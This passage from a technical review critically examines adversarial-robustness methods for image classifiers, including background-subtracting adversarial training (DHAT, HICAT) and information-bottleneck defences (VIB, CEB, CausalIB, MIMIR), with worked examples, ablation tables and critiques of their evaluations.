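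The measurement supports a weaker claim than that. "Background" here means the regions with low class activation, not the area outside a hand-drawn outline of the animal, so a heat map that spreads out will overlap with more of it. The inverse perturbation also covers the whole image, including the grass, and pushes every pixel towards the correct class, so the network may be responding to the perturbation in the grass pixels and not to the grass itself.

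### DHAT subtracts all of it

DHAT, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, starts with a mask. Grad-CAM, run on a separate pretrained ResNet-18, marks the parts of the natural image that matter most for its class. DHAT blacks out those parts of the inverse image to leave only the background, x⁺_B, and passes this through the network in training. With u for the logits, the corrected target is

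$$u^* = u(x^+) - u(x^+_B)$$

The first added loss is the KL divergence from softmax(u*) to the prediction on the attacked image. As in logit pairing, the output for one image is the target for the output for another.

Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities. The target for class k is proportional to f_k(x⁺)/f_k(x⁺_B), so a background that favours deer lowers the target for deer, and a background that favours no class changes nothing. Bayes' rule partly justifies this. If object and background are independent evidence once the label is known, and all classes are equally common, the probability given both is proportional to the product of the probabilities given each. Dividing by the probability given the background and renormalising then leaves exactly the probability given the object. But this works only if the network gives sensible probabilities for an image with the object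 blacked out, which is unlike anything it normally trains on. An accurate mask also leaves a hole in the shape of the object, such as a horse, so the masked image still contains some of the content.

Subtracting the background evidence also makes the target less confident when the background favours the correct class. Softer targets can reduce overfitting whatever the reason for softening them, so a fair control would soften the UIAT target by the same amount without using a mask.

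The second added loss concerns the direction of the logits. Writing u⁺ for u(x⁺) and u_B for u(x⁺_B), it is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = -\Big\|\,u^+ - \frac{u^+\!\cdot u_B}{\|u_B\|^2}\,u_B\Big\|$$

The fraction projects u⁺ onto the background logits, and the difference is the part of u⁺ perpendicular to them. Zhang and colleagues intend this loss to make the prediction less explainable by the background. But it rewards a longer perpendicular part without penalizing the part along the background logits. Doubling every logit in u⁺ doubles the reward and leaves the angle between u⁺ and the background logits unchanged, so the other losses have to stop the logits from growing. DHAT gives both added losses a weight of 1.

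### HICAT subtracts a share set for each image

Two years later, the same group argued in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that DHAT removes too much background evidence. They used SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to remove the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes and barely fell, or even rose, for others. A snowplough, for instance, is easier to recognize in snow. The paper's method, HICAT, therefore tries to keep helpful backgrounds and subtract misleading ones.

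Before adversarial training, it builds a bias score. A frozen ResNet-18 supplies a Grad-CAM heat map, and pixels with a value of at least 0.5 count as foreground. Replacing these with Gaussian noise gives a background-only image, x_B. A second ResNet-18, the proxy, then estimates the probability p of the correct class with and without the object:

$$s^+ = \max\big(p(y|x)-p(y|x_B),\,0\big), \qquad s^- = \max\big(p(y|x_B)-p(y|x),\,0\big)$$

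$$b = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi}$$

The constant ξ prevents division by zero. Luo and colleagues read a positive b as a supportive or neutral background and a negative b as a misleading one. Computing b for every image at every step would be slow, so a third ResNet-18 learns to predict it. On CIFAR-10, this regressor trains on 1,000 images for 20 epochs. HICAT then freezes it and uses its prediction, b̂, to set a gate w and correct the target:

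$$w = \frac{1-\hat b}{2}, \qquad u^* = u^+ - w\,u_B$$

As in DHAT, u_B comes from the inverse image with its foreground blacked out, and the consistency loss is the KL divergence from softmax(u*) to the attacked image's prediction. HICAT multiplies the orthogonality loss by 1 − |b̂|, which gives it the most weight when the background's role is unclear. The total loss is an ordinary adversarial training loss plus the consistency and orthogonality losses, each with a weight of 1.

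Take an invented photograph of a horse at the edge of a forest. The proxy gives "horse" a probability of 0.70 for the whole image and 0.15 for the background alone. So s⁺ = 0.55, s⁻ = 0 and b is almost exactly 1. Suppose the regressor predicts b̂ = 0.8, which makes the gate w = 0.1. With three classes, the targets are:

| Quantity | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of the inverse image, u⁺ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
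| Logits of its background, u_B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Target probabilities without correction | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| HICAT's logits, u⁺ − 0.1u_B | 3 | 1.85 | 0 |
| HICAT's target probabilities | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| DHAT's logits, u⁺ − u_B | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DHAT's target probabilities | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the attacked image has logits (1, 2, 0), the network calls it a deer, and HICAT's consistency loss is 0.52. For the orthogonality loss, subtracting the projection of u⁺ onto u_B, which is (0, 2, 0), leaves (3, 0, 0), a vector of length 3. The weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the loss is −0.6. Raising the logit for "dog" from 0 to 3 would lengthen the perpendicular part to 4.24 and lower this loss, even though the network could no longer tell the horse from a dog.

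The forest in this example is misleading because on its own it suggests a deer. Yet the score is close to +1, and HICAT leaves 90% of the background's evidence in the target.

### What the bias score measures

The scores s⁺ and s⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a single difference, d = p(y|x) − p(y|x_B), so at least one of them is always zero. The bias score simplifies to

$$b = \frac{d}{|d|+\xi}$$

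If ξ is 0.001, a difference of 0.55 gives a score of 0.998 and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.980. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the sign of the difference rather than its size.

The sign is positive whenever the object adds to the proxy's confidence. Luo and colleagues themselves describe s⁺ as the gain attributable to the foreground. Whether the background helps is a separate matter, which depends on how confident the proxy would be if it saw the object alone. Three invented photographs of a horse show how far the two can diverge:

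| Background | Whole image | Background only | Object only | Effect of adding the background | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddock | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Helps by 0.20 | +1 |
| Forest | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.90 | Hurts by 0.20 | +1 |
| Stable, horse half hidden | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Helps by 0.40 | −1 |

The score is the same for the helpful paddock and the harmful forest, and it is negative only for the stable, the most helpful background of the three. Subtracting the stable can still be justified, because a network that recognizes horses by their stables is relying on style even when it is right. But that reasoning supports removing backgrounds that predict the label, whereas HICAT's stated aim is to keep them. The group's ImageNet experiment, which removed the background and kept the object, is closer to the comparison that HICAT needs.

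The regressor turns these signs into a graded value because training on squared error pushes its prediction towards the average score of similar images. If a share q of them score +1 and the rest −1, the average is 2q − 1 and the gate is 1 − q. Apart from the effect of a small entropy term in the regressor's loss, the gate therefore estimates the probability that covering the object would make the proxy more confident in the correct class.

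This should be rare with a competent proxy, and the regressor's accuracy suggests that it is. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between predicted and actual scores and a mean squared error of 0.035. That correlation leaves at least 1 − 0.89², or about 21%, of the variance in the scores unexplained, so their total variance is at most 0.035/0.21, or about 0.17. Scores of +1 and −1 vary so little only if about 96% or more of the images have scores of the same sign.

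If that sign is positive, the average gate is at most about 0.04 and the weight on the orthogonality loss is usually small too. HICAT would then be close to plain inverse adversarial training with a nearly uncorrected target, which is hard to reconcile with its reported lead over UIAT unless ξ is large enough to make the scores graded. A histogram of the gate values would resolve this.

### Results and ablations

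The main comparison uses a WRN-28-10, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94 | 52.17 | 62.64 | 40.18 |
| DHAT | 83.95 | 53.10 | 65.90 | 41.70 |
| HICAT | 85.92 | 54.56 | 67.12 | 42.85 |

Each step adds 0.9 to 1.5 points of robust accuracy and also raises clean accuracy, which usually falls as robustness improves. The figures for UIAT and DHAT match to two decimal places in both papers, which suggests that Luo and colleagues reused them.

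The UIAT baseline in DHAT's ablation looks weak. On a ResNet-18, it had a clean accuracy of 78.03% and a robust accuracy of 48.35%, whereas Dong and colleagues had reported 85.01% and 49.11% for UIAT on the same architecture. Full DHAT reached 79.28% and 50.25%, so its robust accuracy is 1.1 points higher than in the original UIAT result and its clean accuracy is 5.7 points lower.

In that ablation, the corrected target, the part of DHAT that subtracts background evidence, raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points on its own. The orthogonality loss alone raised it more, by 1.4 points.

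Zhang and colleagues also point to DHAT's smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, which they treat as a measure of reliance on spurious features. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 7.92 points for UIAT and 3.51 for DHAT. But DHAT's robust accuracy on training images is 56.61%, while UIAT's would be about 60.1% if both gaps use AutoAttack. About 3.5 points of the 4.4-point reduction would then come from fitting the training images less well, an effect many regularizers would also have.

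The most informative ablation of HICAT varies how the method sets the weights. The fixed version uses b̂ = 0 for every image, so it subtracts half the background logits and applies the orthogonality loss at full strength. The class-wise version gives every image the average score of its class.

| Weights in HICAT, WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 83.51 | 52.99 |
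| One per class | 84.62 | 53.73 |
| One per image | 85.92 | 54.56 |

The fixed version subtracts half as much as DHAT and scores within 0.1 points of it, so the amount subtracted seems to matter little in that range. Moving from fixed to class-wise weights changes both their average and how they vary. If most per-image scores are near +1, much of the 0.7-point gain could come from subtracting less everywhere. A constant gate set to the learned average would test this. Moving from class-wise to image-wise weights adds 0.8 points and is a better test of the per-image score, because it leaves the average gate in each class unchanged.

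The 0.8-point difference may be no more than noise. In a separate ablation on a ResNet-18, one row appears to add only the bias estimator, without either of the losses that use its output. This shouldn't affect training, yet robust accuracy rises from 48.21% to 48.70%. Using the estimator in either the consistency loss or the orthogonality loss gives only a slightly larger gain, about 0.6 points. Full HICAT reaches 79.28% clean accuracy, 57.21% under ten-step PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack. These figures are identical to those for full DHAT on the same network, so at face value the adaptive gate adds nothing there.

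### Whether the masks give HICAT an advantage

HICAT and DHAT get their masks from different models. DHAT uses a ResNet-18 trained with what Zhang and colleagues call "simple training". HICAT uses a ResNet-18 from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially robust models, but Luo and colleagues do not say which one. Some networks of this size are robust because they were trained on extra data. Dong and colleagues list one, trained with a million synthetic images, that reaches 56.66% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, two points above HICAT's much larger network. If HICAT's masks came from such a model, HICAT could have benefited indirectly from data that was not used to train the baselines. A heat map carries far less information than a set of predictions, but it could still give the network a more accurate location for the object.

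Mask quality matters. Both papers test other ways of making masks for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and DHAT's results also appear in its published *Supplementary Materials* (2025). SOLO and SAM are segmentation models, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM trace a prediction back to the pixels that contributed to it.

| Source of masks | DHAT, AutoAttack | HICAT, AutoAttack | DHAT, clean | HICAT, clean |
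|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.10 | 54.56 | 83.95 | 85.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.04 | 55.08 | 83.97 | 86.38 |
| SOLO | 54.93 | 55.62 | 84.26 | 86.81 |
| SAM | 56.38 | 56.10 | 85.65 | 87.42 |

Switching from Grad-CAM to SAM raises DHAT's robust accuracy by 3.3 points, more than twice HICAT's lead in the main comparison. When both methods use SAM masks, DHAT's robust accuracy is 0.3 points higher than HICAT's, although HICAT still leads by 1.8 points in clean accuracy. The adaptive gate's robustness advantage therefore disappears when both methods have good masks from the same source. This makes it plausible, though not proven, that HICAT's lead with Grad-CAM comes from the RobustBench model. Running DHAT with HICAT's mask model would test this directly.

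The SAM results are also the best evidence that locating the object helps. However, SAM learned to segment from a very large collection of other images, and standard adversarial training does not use that information.

### Attacks and irregularities in the tables

Neither group reports an adaptive attack, but this matters less than for many defences because the masks, proxy, regressor and gate are used only during training. The trained model is an ordinary classifier that AutoAttack can attack directly. Luo and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 500 steps and found that HICAT remained more robust than the methods they compared it with.

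Weaker attacks make these methods look better. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, DHAT leads UIAT by 1.8 points, twice its lead under AutoAttack. DHAT's accuracy is 59.87% under PGD and 53.10% under AutoAttack. Both groups also tested attacks generated using other networks. On AutoAttack images generated using three other architectures, DHAT's WRN-28-10 was 1.1 to 1.4 points more accurate than UIAT's.

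A more serious concern is that some of the published numbers are too regular. Luo and colleagues compare four methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, and robust accuracy rises by exactly the same amounts on all three datasets: 1.50 points from MART, an earlier variant of adversarial training, to UIAT, 0.93 from UIAT to DHAT and 1.46 from DHAT to HICAT. Similarly, in DHAT's supplement, when generated training images are added to CIFAR-10, all seven methods gain exactly 2.50 points under AutoAttack when a WRN-28-10 replaces a ResNet-18.

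Separately trained networks almost never differ by the same amount to a hundredth of a point, especially on datasets as different as handwritten digits and photographs. An error in compiling the tables might explain the pattern, but neither paper comments on it. The CIFAR-10 gains of 0.93 and 1.46 points are the main results for DHAT and HICAT, so they need an independent rerun before they count as evidence that subtracting background evidence makes a classifier more robust.

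## Information bottlenecks with a causal term

DHAT and HICAT have to locate an image's background before they can subtract it, but an information bottleneck doesn't need this step. It limits how much a network's representation retains about the whole image, while keeping the information that predicts the label. CausalIB adds a loss derived from a causal graph to such a bottleneck. Neither the bottleneck nor CausalIB trains on adversarial images, so any robustness would come without the extra computation of running attacks during training.

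### From mutual information to a loss

The information bottleneck looks for a representation Z that solves

$$\min_{p(z|x)}\; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes information about the image, with weight β. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a representation could discard nearly everything in a photograph and still support perfect classification.

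Computing either term exactly is infeasible for photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a network can minimize. Their method, VIB, maps each image x to a Gaussian distribution p(z|x) with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and a classifier q predicts the label from a sample z drawn from that distribution.

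The bound on the first term uses the identity I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. No classifier's average cross-entropy can be lower than H(Y|Z), so

$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\log q(y|z)$$

H(Y) is fixed, which leaves ordinary cross-entropy to minimize. For the second term, take any reference distribution r(z). Then

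$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. Together the bounds give the VIB loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y|z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]$$

With a standard Gaussian for r, each dimension of Z contributes ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to the KL divergence. If μ = 1, the contribution is 0.5 with σ = 1 and 2.31 with σ = 0.1. Precise codes increase the divergence, so training favors leaving noise in any dimension that does not help the network classify.

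### Why compression might remove fragile features

Alemi and colleagues expected this noise to block attacks because it can mask the effect of a small perturbation. A perturbation that moves μ by 0.2 shifts it by 0.2 standard deviations when σ = 1, but by 2 standard deviations when σ = 0.1. Compression should also favour features that the label depends on over incidental detail.

Neither argument guarantees robustness. The penalty limits how far apart the codes of natural images lie, but not how far a small pixel change can move a code within that range. If the earlier layers amplify the change enough to move μ by 2, noise with σ = 1 no longer hides it.

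Mutual information also does not measure how easily an attacker can change a feature. Suppose two features each reveal the class perfectly by their sign. One has a value of ±0.5 and the other, a faint pattern, has a value of ±0.01. The sign of either carries one bit about the label and one bit about the image, so the bottleneck objective gives both the same score. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.03, can flip the sign of only the faint one.

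### Early claims of robustness

The first experiments nevertheless looked promising. On MNIST, the original C&W attack reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks remained significantly more accurate over a broad range of β. On ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues tried to make networks label 30 photographs as soccer balls. The attack always succeeded against ordinary networks but produced the soccer ball label for only 17 of the 30 images with VIB. It still changed the predicted class of all 30, but the perturbations had to be nearly seven times as large as for a comparable network without the bottleneck.

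*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) tightened the bound. Its conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the information about the image that the label does not already provide, I(Z;X|Y). In practice, it replaces the single reference distribution r(z) with one Gaussian per class. With noise of fixed size, the penalty becomes half the squared distance between an image's code and a learned centre for its class. ATDA's margin term also pulls images towards class centres, but without using information theory.

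Several CEB networks beat the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. They also had higher clean accuracy, at 93.9% to 95.1% compared with 87.3%.

Two details of the experiment give reason for doubt. Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales activations during training. CEB networks of the same size that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under attack. Their PGD attack also used steps so small that all of them together could move a pixel by at most 4/3 of the budget, too little to cross the permitted range.

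Fischer argued in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) that these networks do not mask gradients, because a CEB network was even more robust to attacks generated on other networks. This is weak evidence, since perturbations tailored to one network often fail on another, whether or not the second network masks its gradients.

*Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) applies a bottleneck to every layer and reports better robustness with and without adversarial training. It replaces mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that is easier to estimate. Roughly, HSIC is large when images that are similar as inputs also have similar representations.

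### CausalIB treats noise as an instrument

Hua and colleagues address a limitation of all these methods. In their graph, style S is a common cause of the image and the label, so it helps predict the label and a bottleneck may keep it. They therefore add a loss based on instrumental variables, a standard tool for estimating a causal effect when a hidden common cause distorts the correlation. CausalDiff also combines a bottleneck with a causal graph, but inside a diffusion model.

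An instrument is a variable that shifts the cause, is independent of the hidden common cause, and affects the outcome only through the cause. In the linear model behind CausalIB, r is the instrument:

$$x = w_{sx}s + w_{rx}r + u_x, \qquad y = w_{xy}x + w_{sy}s + u_y$$

The w's are fixed weights and the u's are unexplained variation. The aim is to find w_xy, the effect of x on y. Suppose w_sx = w_rx = w_xy = 1, w_sy = 2, and s and u_x are independent with variance 1. Without the instrument, regressing y on x gives a slope of 2, twice the true effect, because style raises both variables. If r increases by 1 while s and the u's stay fixed, x and y both rise by 1, so the ratio of the changes gives the correct slope of 1.

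CausalIB uses the Gaussian noise in VIB's feature layer as the instrument. Let h(z) be the network's output as a function of the feature z. Each noise sample r_i gives an estimate of the slope, and the loss penalizes differences between these estimates:

$$w_i = \frac{h(z+r_i)-h(z)}{r_i}, \qquad L_{\text{slope}} = \sum_{i\neq j}\|w_i-w_j\|$$

Training minimizes the VIB loss plus λL_slope.

### What the slope loss penalizes

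A one-dimensional example shows the effect of this loss. Take z = 1, noise samples of +0.5 and −0.5, and two possible output functions:

| Output function | Slope for r = +0.5 | Slope for r = −0.5 | Difference penalized | Largest output change if z moves by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(z) = z² | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| h(z) = 10z | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The loss prefers the straight line, although its output changes four times as much under the same shift. For any smooth function and small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

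$$w_i - w_j \approx \tfrac12\,h''(z)\,(r_i-r_j)$$

so the loss measures curvature, the amount by which the function departs from a straight line. Other researchers had already proposed penalties on curvature and on departures from local linearity as defences, with no causal graph. Such penalties usually act on the loss as a function of the pixels. CausalIB's acts on a late feature layer, so the earlier layers can still turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in z.

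The noise is a vector, but the formula for w_i treats it as a single number. If the code divides by the vector's length, noise in opposite directions gives slopes of opposite sign, so even a straight line incurs a penalty that grows with its steepness. The loss would then also limit the size of the gradient. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (Zhai and Zhang, 2021) traces gradient penalties to double backpropagation, an early method that trains a network to reduce both its loss and the loss's sensitivity to the input.

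The causal interpretation adds little to this. Artificial noise meets the conditions for an instrument, but there is no confounding to remove here. The outcome y is the network's output for a given image, and the network is a known function, so backpropagation can compute its slope directly. An instrument is useful when nobody can intervene on x while holding style fixed, but that intervention is easy inside a network.

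If the linear model were correct, L_slope would also always be zero, because every noise sample would yield the same slope. The weight on style, w_sy, cancels out of each difference, so minimizing the loss cannot reduce that weight. For example, a network that recognizes dogs by the grass around them can have equal slopes. Any benefit must come from smoothing a nonlinear network, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model does not fit deep networks accurately.

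### CausalIB's results

On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with ε = 8/255. CiiV, included for comparison, is a causal method that applies an instrument to the image itself. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 91.93 | 22.81 | 18.60 |
| CiiV | 89.50 | 33.62 | 26.33 |
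| CausalIB | 91.76 | 35.89 | 28.7 |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.39 | 61.20 | Not tested |

CausalIB gained 13 points over VIB under PGD and 10 under AutoAttack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With a ResNet-34, the gain under AutoAttack was 8.7 points. But adversarial training was 25 points more robust than CausalIB under PGD. Hua and colleagues concede that adversarial training remains the strongest defence and suggest combining it with CausalIB, but they did not test the combination.

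The result for adversarial training is suspiciously high. It exceeds the 57.7% that early-stopped PGD training reached with a much stronger architecture, which suggests that the PGD attack in this comparison was weaker than usual. If so, the PGD figures for VIB and CausalIB are probably too high as well.

On MNIST, with a budget of 50/255, the slope loss raised accuracy under PGD from 38.98% to 53.71%. PGD adversarial training reached 69.84%. The gain depends heavily on the two weights:

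| Bottleneck weight β | Without slope loss | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | Not reported | 16.88 | 15.33 | 12.16 |
| 0.01 | 41.84 | 34.41 | 29.65 | 33.90 | 28.73 |
| 0.05 | 38.98 | 50.42 | 53.71 | 49.69 | 20.49 |

The 41.84% is the main VIB result, and Hua and colleagues state that VIB works best with β = 0.01. At that setting, every value of λ they tried made the network less robust. CausalIB's gain over VIB at its best is 11.9 points instead of 14.7, and achieving it requires a different β.

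### How the robustness of bottlenecks collapsed

CausalIB builds on a method that an earlier re-evaluation had cast doubt on. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, retrained VIB and CEB networks, usually ten per setting, and attacked them more thoroughly.

On MNIST, the VIB networks did well under FGSM, but at a budget of 0.5 their accuracy was still above the 10% expected from guessing. No classifier should beat guessing at that budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn all images the same grey. The higher accuracy is therefore a sign of gradient masking.

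Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2 from many random starting points. With enough restarts, the accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. When attacked with restarts at a budget of 0.1, they could be less robust than networks trained without a bottleneck.

On CIFAR-10, the usual 20-step PGD attack proved unreliable even for ordinary networks. Some networks with no defence at all scored above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. The stronger evaluation combined three attacks:

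- APGD-CE, with 100 steps and 5 restarts.
- The same procedure on the rescaled margin loss that AutoAttack uses, again with 100 steps and 5 restarts.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at different wrong classes using a margin loss, with 200 steps and 10 restarts.

Under this combination, the undefended networks scored zero and the highest-scoring CEB network scored 15.8%. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, and the comparison excludes runs that fell to chance accuracy during training. Plots of the best network's loss around test images were very flat, unlike the smooth slopes that adversarial training produces.

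Some CEB networks were clearly better than undefended ones under the strongest attack, so Korshunova and colleagues do not conclude that bottlenecks are useless. The cause of the variation is unknown. Part of it may come from attacks that still missed adversarial examples, in which case 15.8% overstates robustness.

They also built a toy problem in which a bottleneck should succeed. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ always has the label's sign and a magnitude of up to 10. Feature x₂ has the label's sign only 90% of the time and a magnitude of at most 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep one bit, the sign of x₁, and ignore x₂.

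In practice, a VIB classifier used both features, so an attacker could lower its accuracy by shifting x₂ by 1. For example, if a classifier scores points by x₁ + 3x₂, subtracting 1 from x₂ at the point (1, 0.5) changes the score from 2.5 to −0.5 and flips the prediction. Like style in CausalIB's graph, x₂ is correlated with the label but unreliable, and compression did not remove it even with only two features. Korshunova and colleagues could not identify the reason, but suggest the approximate loss and the training procedure as possibilities.

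A second toy problem has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weakly informative features that an attacker can reverse. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier there when it classified from random samples of Z, but not when it used the mean of Z.

More recent evidence comes from privacy research. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks trained with a mutual-information penalty meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. At a budget of about 8/255, accuracy was at most 0.4%. At a budget of 0.0005, far less than one brightness step, the penalized networks were less accurate than undefended ones in all four combinations of dataset and architecture. At 0.0025, the results were mixed.

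### Why CausalIB's sanity checks are not enough

Hua and colleagues cite the re-evaluation and offer four checks as evidence that CausalIB does not mask gradients:

- Accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD.
- Accuracy is higher under black-box attacks than under white-box ones.
- Accuracy is higher under a weak attack, FGSM, than under a strong one, PGD.
- Accuracy falls to chance or below when the budget is very large.

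The list contains only three different checks, because the comparison of FGSM with PGD appears twice. Failing any of them is a strong sign of gradient masking, but passing them all does not rule it out. For example, PGD can find more adversarial examples than FGSM and still miss most of those that exist.

VIB is a counterexample. It passed that check in the MNIST experiments of Hua and colleagues, with 66.06% accuracy under FGSM and 41.84% under PGD. But attacks with restarts reduced accuracy to zero on Korshunova's VIB networks, which were similar and were tested at nearly the same perturbation budget. Hua and colleagues report no restarts for CausalIB and do not say whether their attacks averaged gradients over the random noise.

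The black-box check also provides limited reassurance. On CIFAR-10, CausalIB scored 36.02% under black-box PGD and 35.89% under white-box PGD, so full access to the network barely helped the attacker. The black-box attacks may have come from a very similar network, since they were also nearly as effective as white-box attacks against the undefended baseline. But if that network also has misleading gradients, its attacks will be weak for the same reason as the white-box ones. VIB fails the check outright under FGSM, because its accuracy was lower in the black-box test (39.40%) than in the white-box test (41.89%).

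The last check shows that attacks succeed once they can nearly erase the image, so it is weak evidence of robustness at a budget of 8/255. Hua and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive C&W attack. On MNIST, even the undefended network kept 88.92% accuracy under this attack, so CausalIB's 96.55% is no evidence of robustness.

AutoAttack provides better evidence. CausalIB's 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests some real robustness, but it is seven points below the PGD result, so PGD missed many adversarial examples. On MNIST, Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, less than a sixth of their PGD budget, so the resulting 95.10% does not test the 53.71% measured under PGD. The three-attack evaluation of Korshunova and colleagues, with gradients averaged over the noise, would be a suitable test for both datasets.

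### Bottlenecks combined with adversarial training

Other researchers responded to the weakness of bottlenecks by changing how training limits information or by adding adversarial images. Zhai and Zhang call the resistance of noise-based bottlenecks to attacks "far less impressive" than the bottlenecks' other results, and they blame the noise. They train a second network to estimate I(Z;X) and train the main network to lower that estimate. Unlike VIB's penalty, which is an upper bound on I(Z;X), the estimate is a lower bound unless the second network is perfect, so lowering it may leave the true information unchanged.

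*Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference* (Qian, Chen and Huang, 2021) uses the same kind of estimate and adds FGSM images to training, since VIB alone was found not to withstand PGD. The network learns to match its output on an attacked image to a separate reference network's output on the clean one. This is an alignment term, so a gain over VIB could come from alignment or from adversarial training. Qian and colleagues argue that these soft targets also prevent label leaking, where a network learns to recognize FGSM's pattern. In CausalIB's comparison, one such network scored 86.32% on FGSM images after FGSM training, slightly more than on clean images, but only 23.40% under PGD.

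A more informative test is *MIMIR*, a method for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, are a different group from the one that proposed AIR. They first train a network without labels by hiding 75% of each image's patches and asking it to reconstruct the image from the rest. An attack perturbs the visible patches to make reconstruction harder, and the target is the clean image. The loss is

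$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \beta\, I(x+\delta;\,Z)$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction, δ is the perturbation and HSIC stands in for the mutual information. Standard adversarial training on labelled images follows.

The theoretical case for the penalty is weak. Xu and colleagues prove that if I(x + δ; Z) is small, a classifier must often give the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels, which they regard as a sign that the reconstruction has removed the attack. But a representation that contains nothing at all also meets this condition. They argue too that the penalty removes only information about the perturbation, because

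$$I(x+\delta;Z) = I(x;Z) + I(\delta;Z)$$

when x and δ are independent. This equation is not true in general. If x and δ are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1 and Z is their sum, the left side is 1.5 bits and the right side is 1 bit. Perturbations from PGD also depend on the image, so they are not independent of it.

The headline gains are large. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer reached 26.17% under AutoAttack with PGD training from scratch and 53.18% with MIMIR's pretraining. Most of this comes from the pretraining and not from the information penalty, as an ablation on a smaller transformer shows:

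| Pretraining before adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from natural images | 69.02 | 42.31 |
| Reconstruction from attacked images | 74.69 | 46.28 |
| With penalty, β = 10⁻⁶ | 74.90 | 46.19 |
| With penalty, β = 10⁻⁵ | 76.30 | 47.60 |
| With penalty, β = 10⁻³ | 69.63 | 43.17 |

Attacking the images during pretraining added 4.0 points of robust accuracy. The penalty added another 1.3 points at the middle of the three weights, added nothing at the smallest, and lowered robust accuracy at the largest.

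On ImageNet, where ε was 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16% when the finetuning attack took two steps, again a gain of 1.3 points. With a one-step attack, the gain was 18 points, from 19.32% to 37.22%, because the single step caused training to fail without the penalty. With other architectures, the full method scored between 0.6 points below and 0.4 points above the best earlier results under AutoAttack.

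Without adversarial finetuning, MIMIR networks scored at most 0.55% under PGD, so pretraining with a bottleneck does not replace adversarial training. Xu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to raise the mutual information along with the classification loss, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 56.63% to 56.31%. Like CausalAdv's style head, the penalty is not used in the final prediction.

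Information bottleneck distillation trains a small network to copy a larger, adversarially trained one. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. The student learns to match the teachers' predictions, and a further loss term matches its intermediate features to those of the robust teacher or of both teachers. This feature-matching term replaces I(Z;X), but it limits the information the student keeps about the input only if the teacher has already discarded that information.

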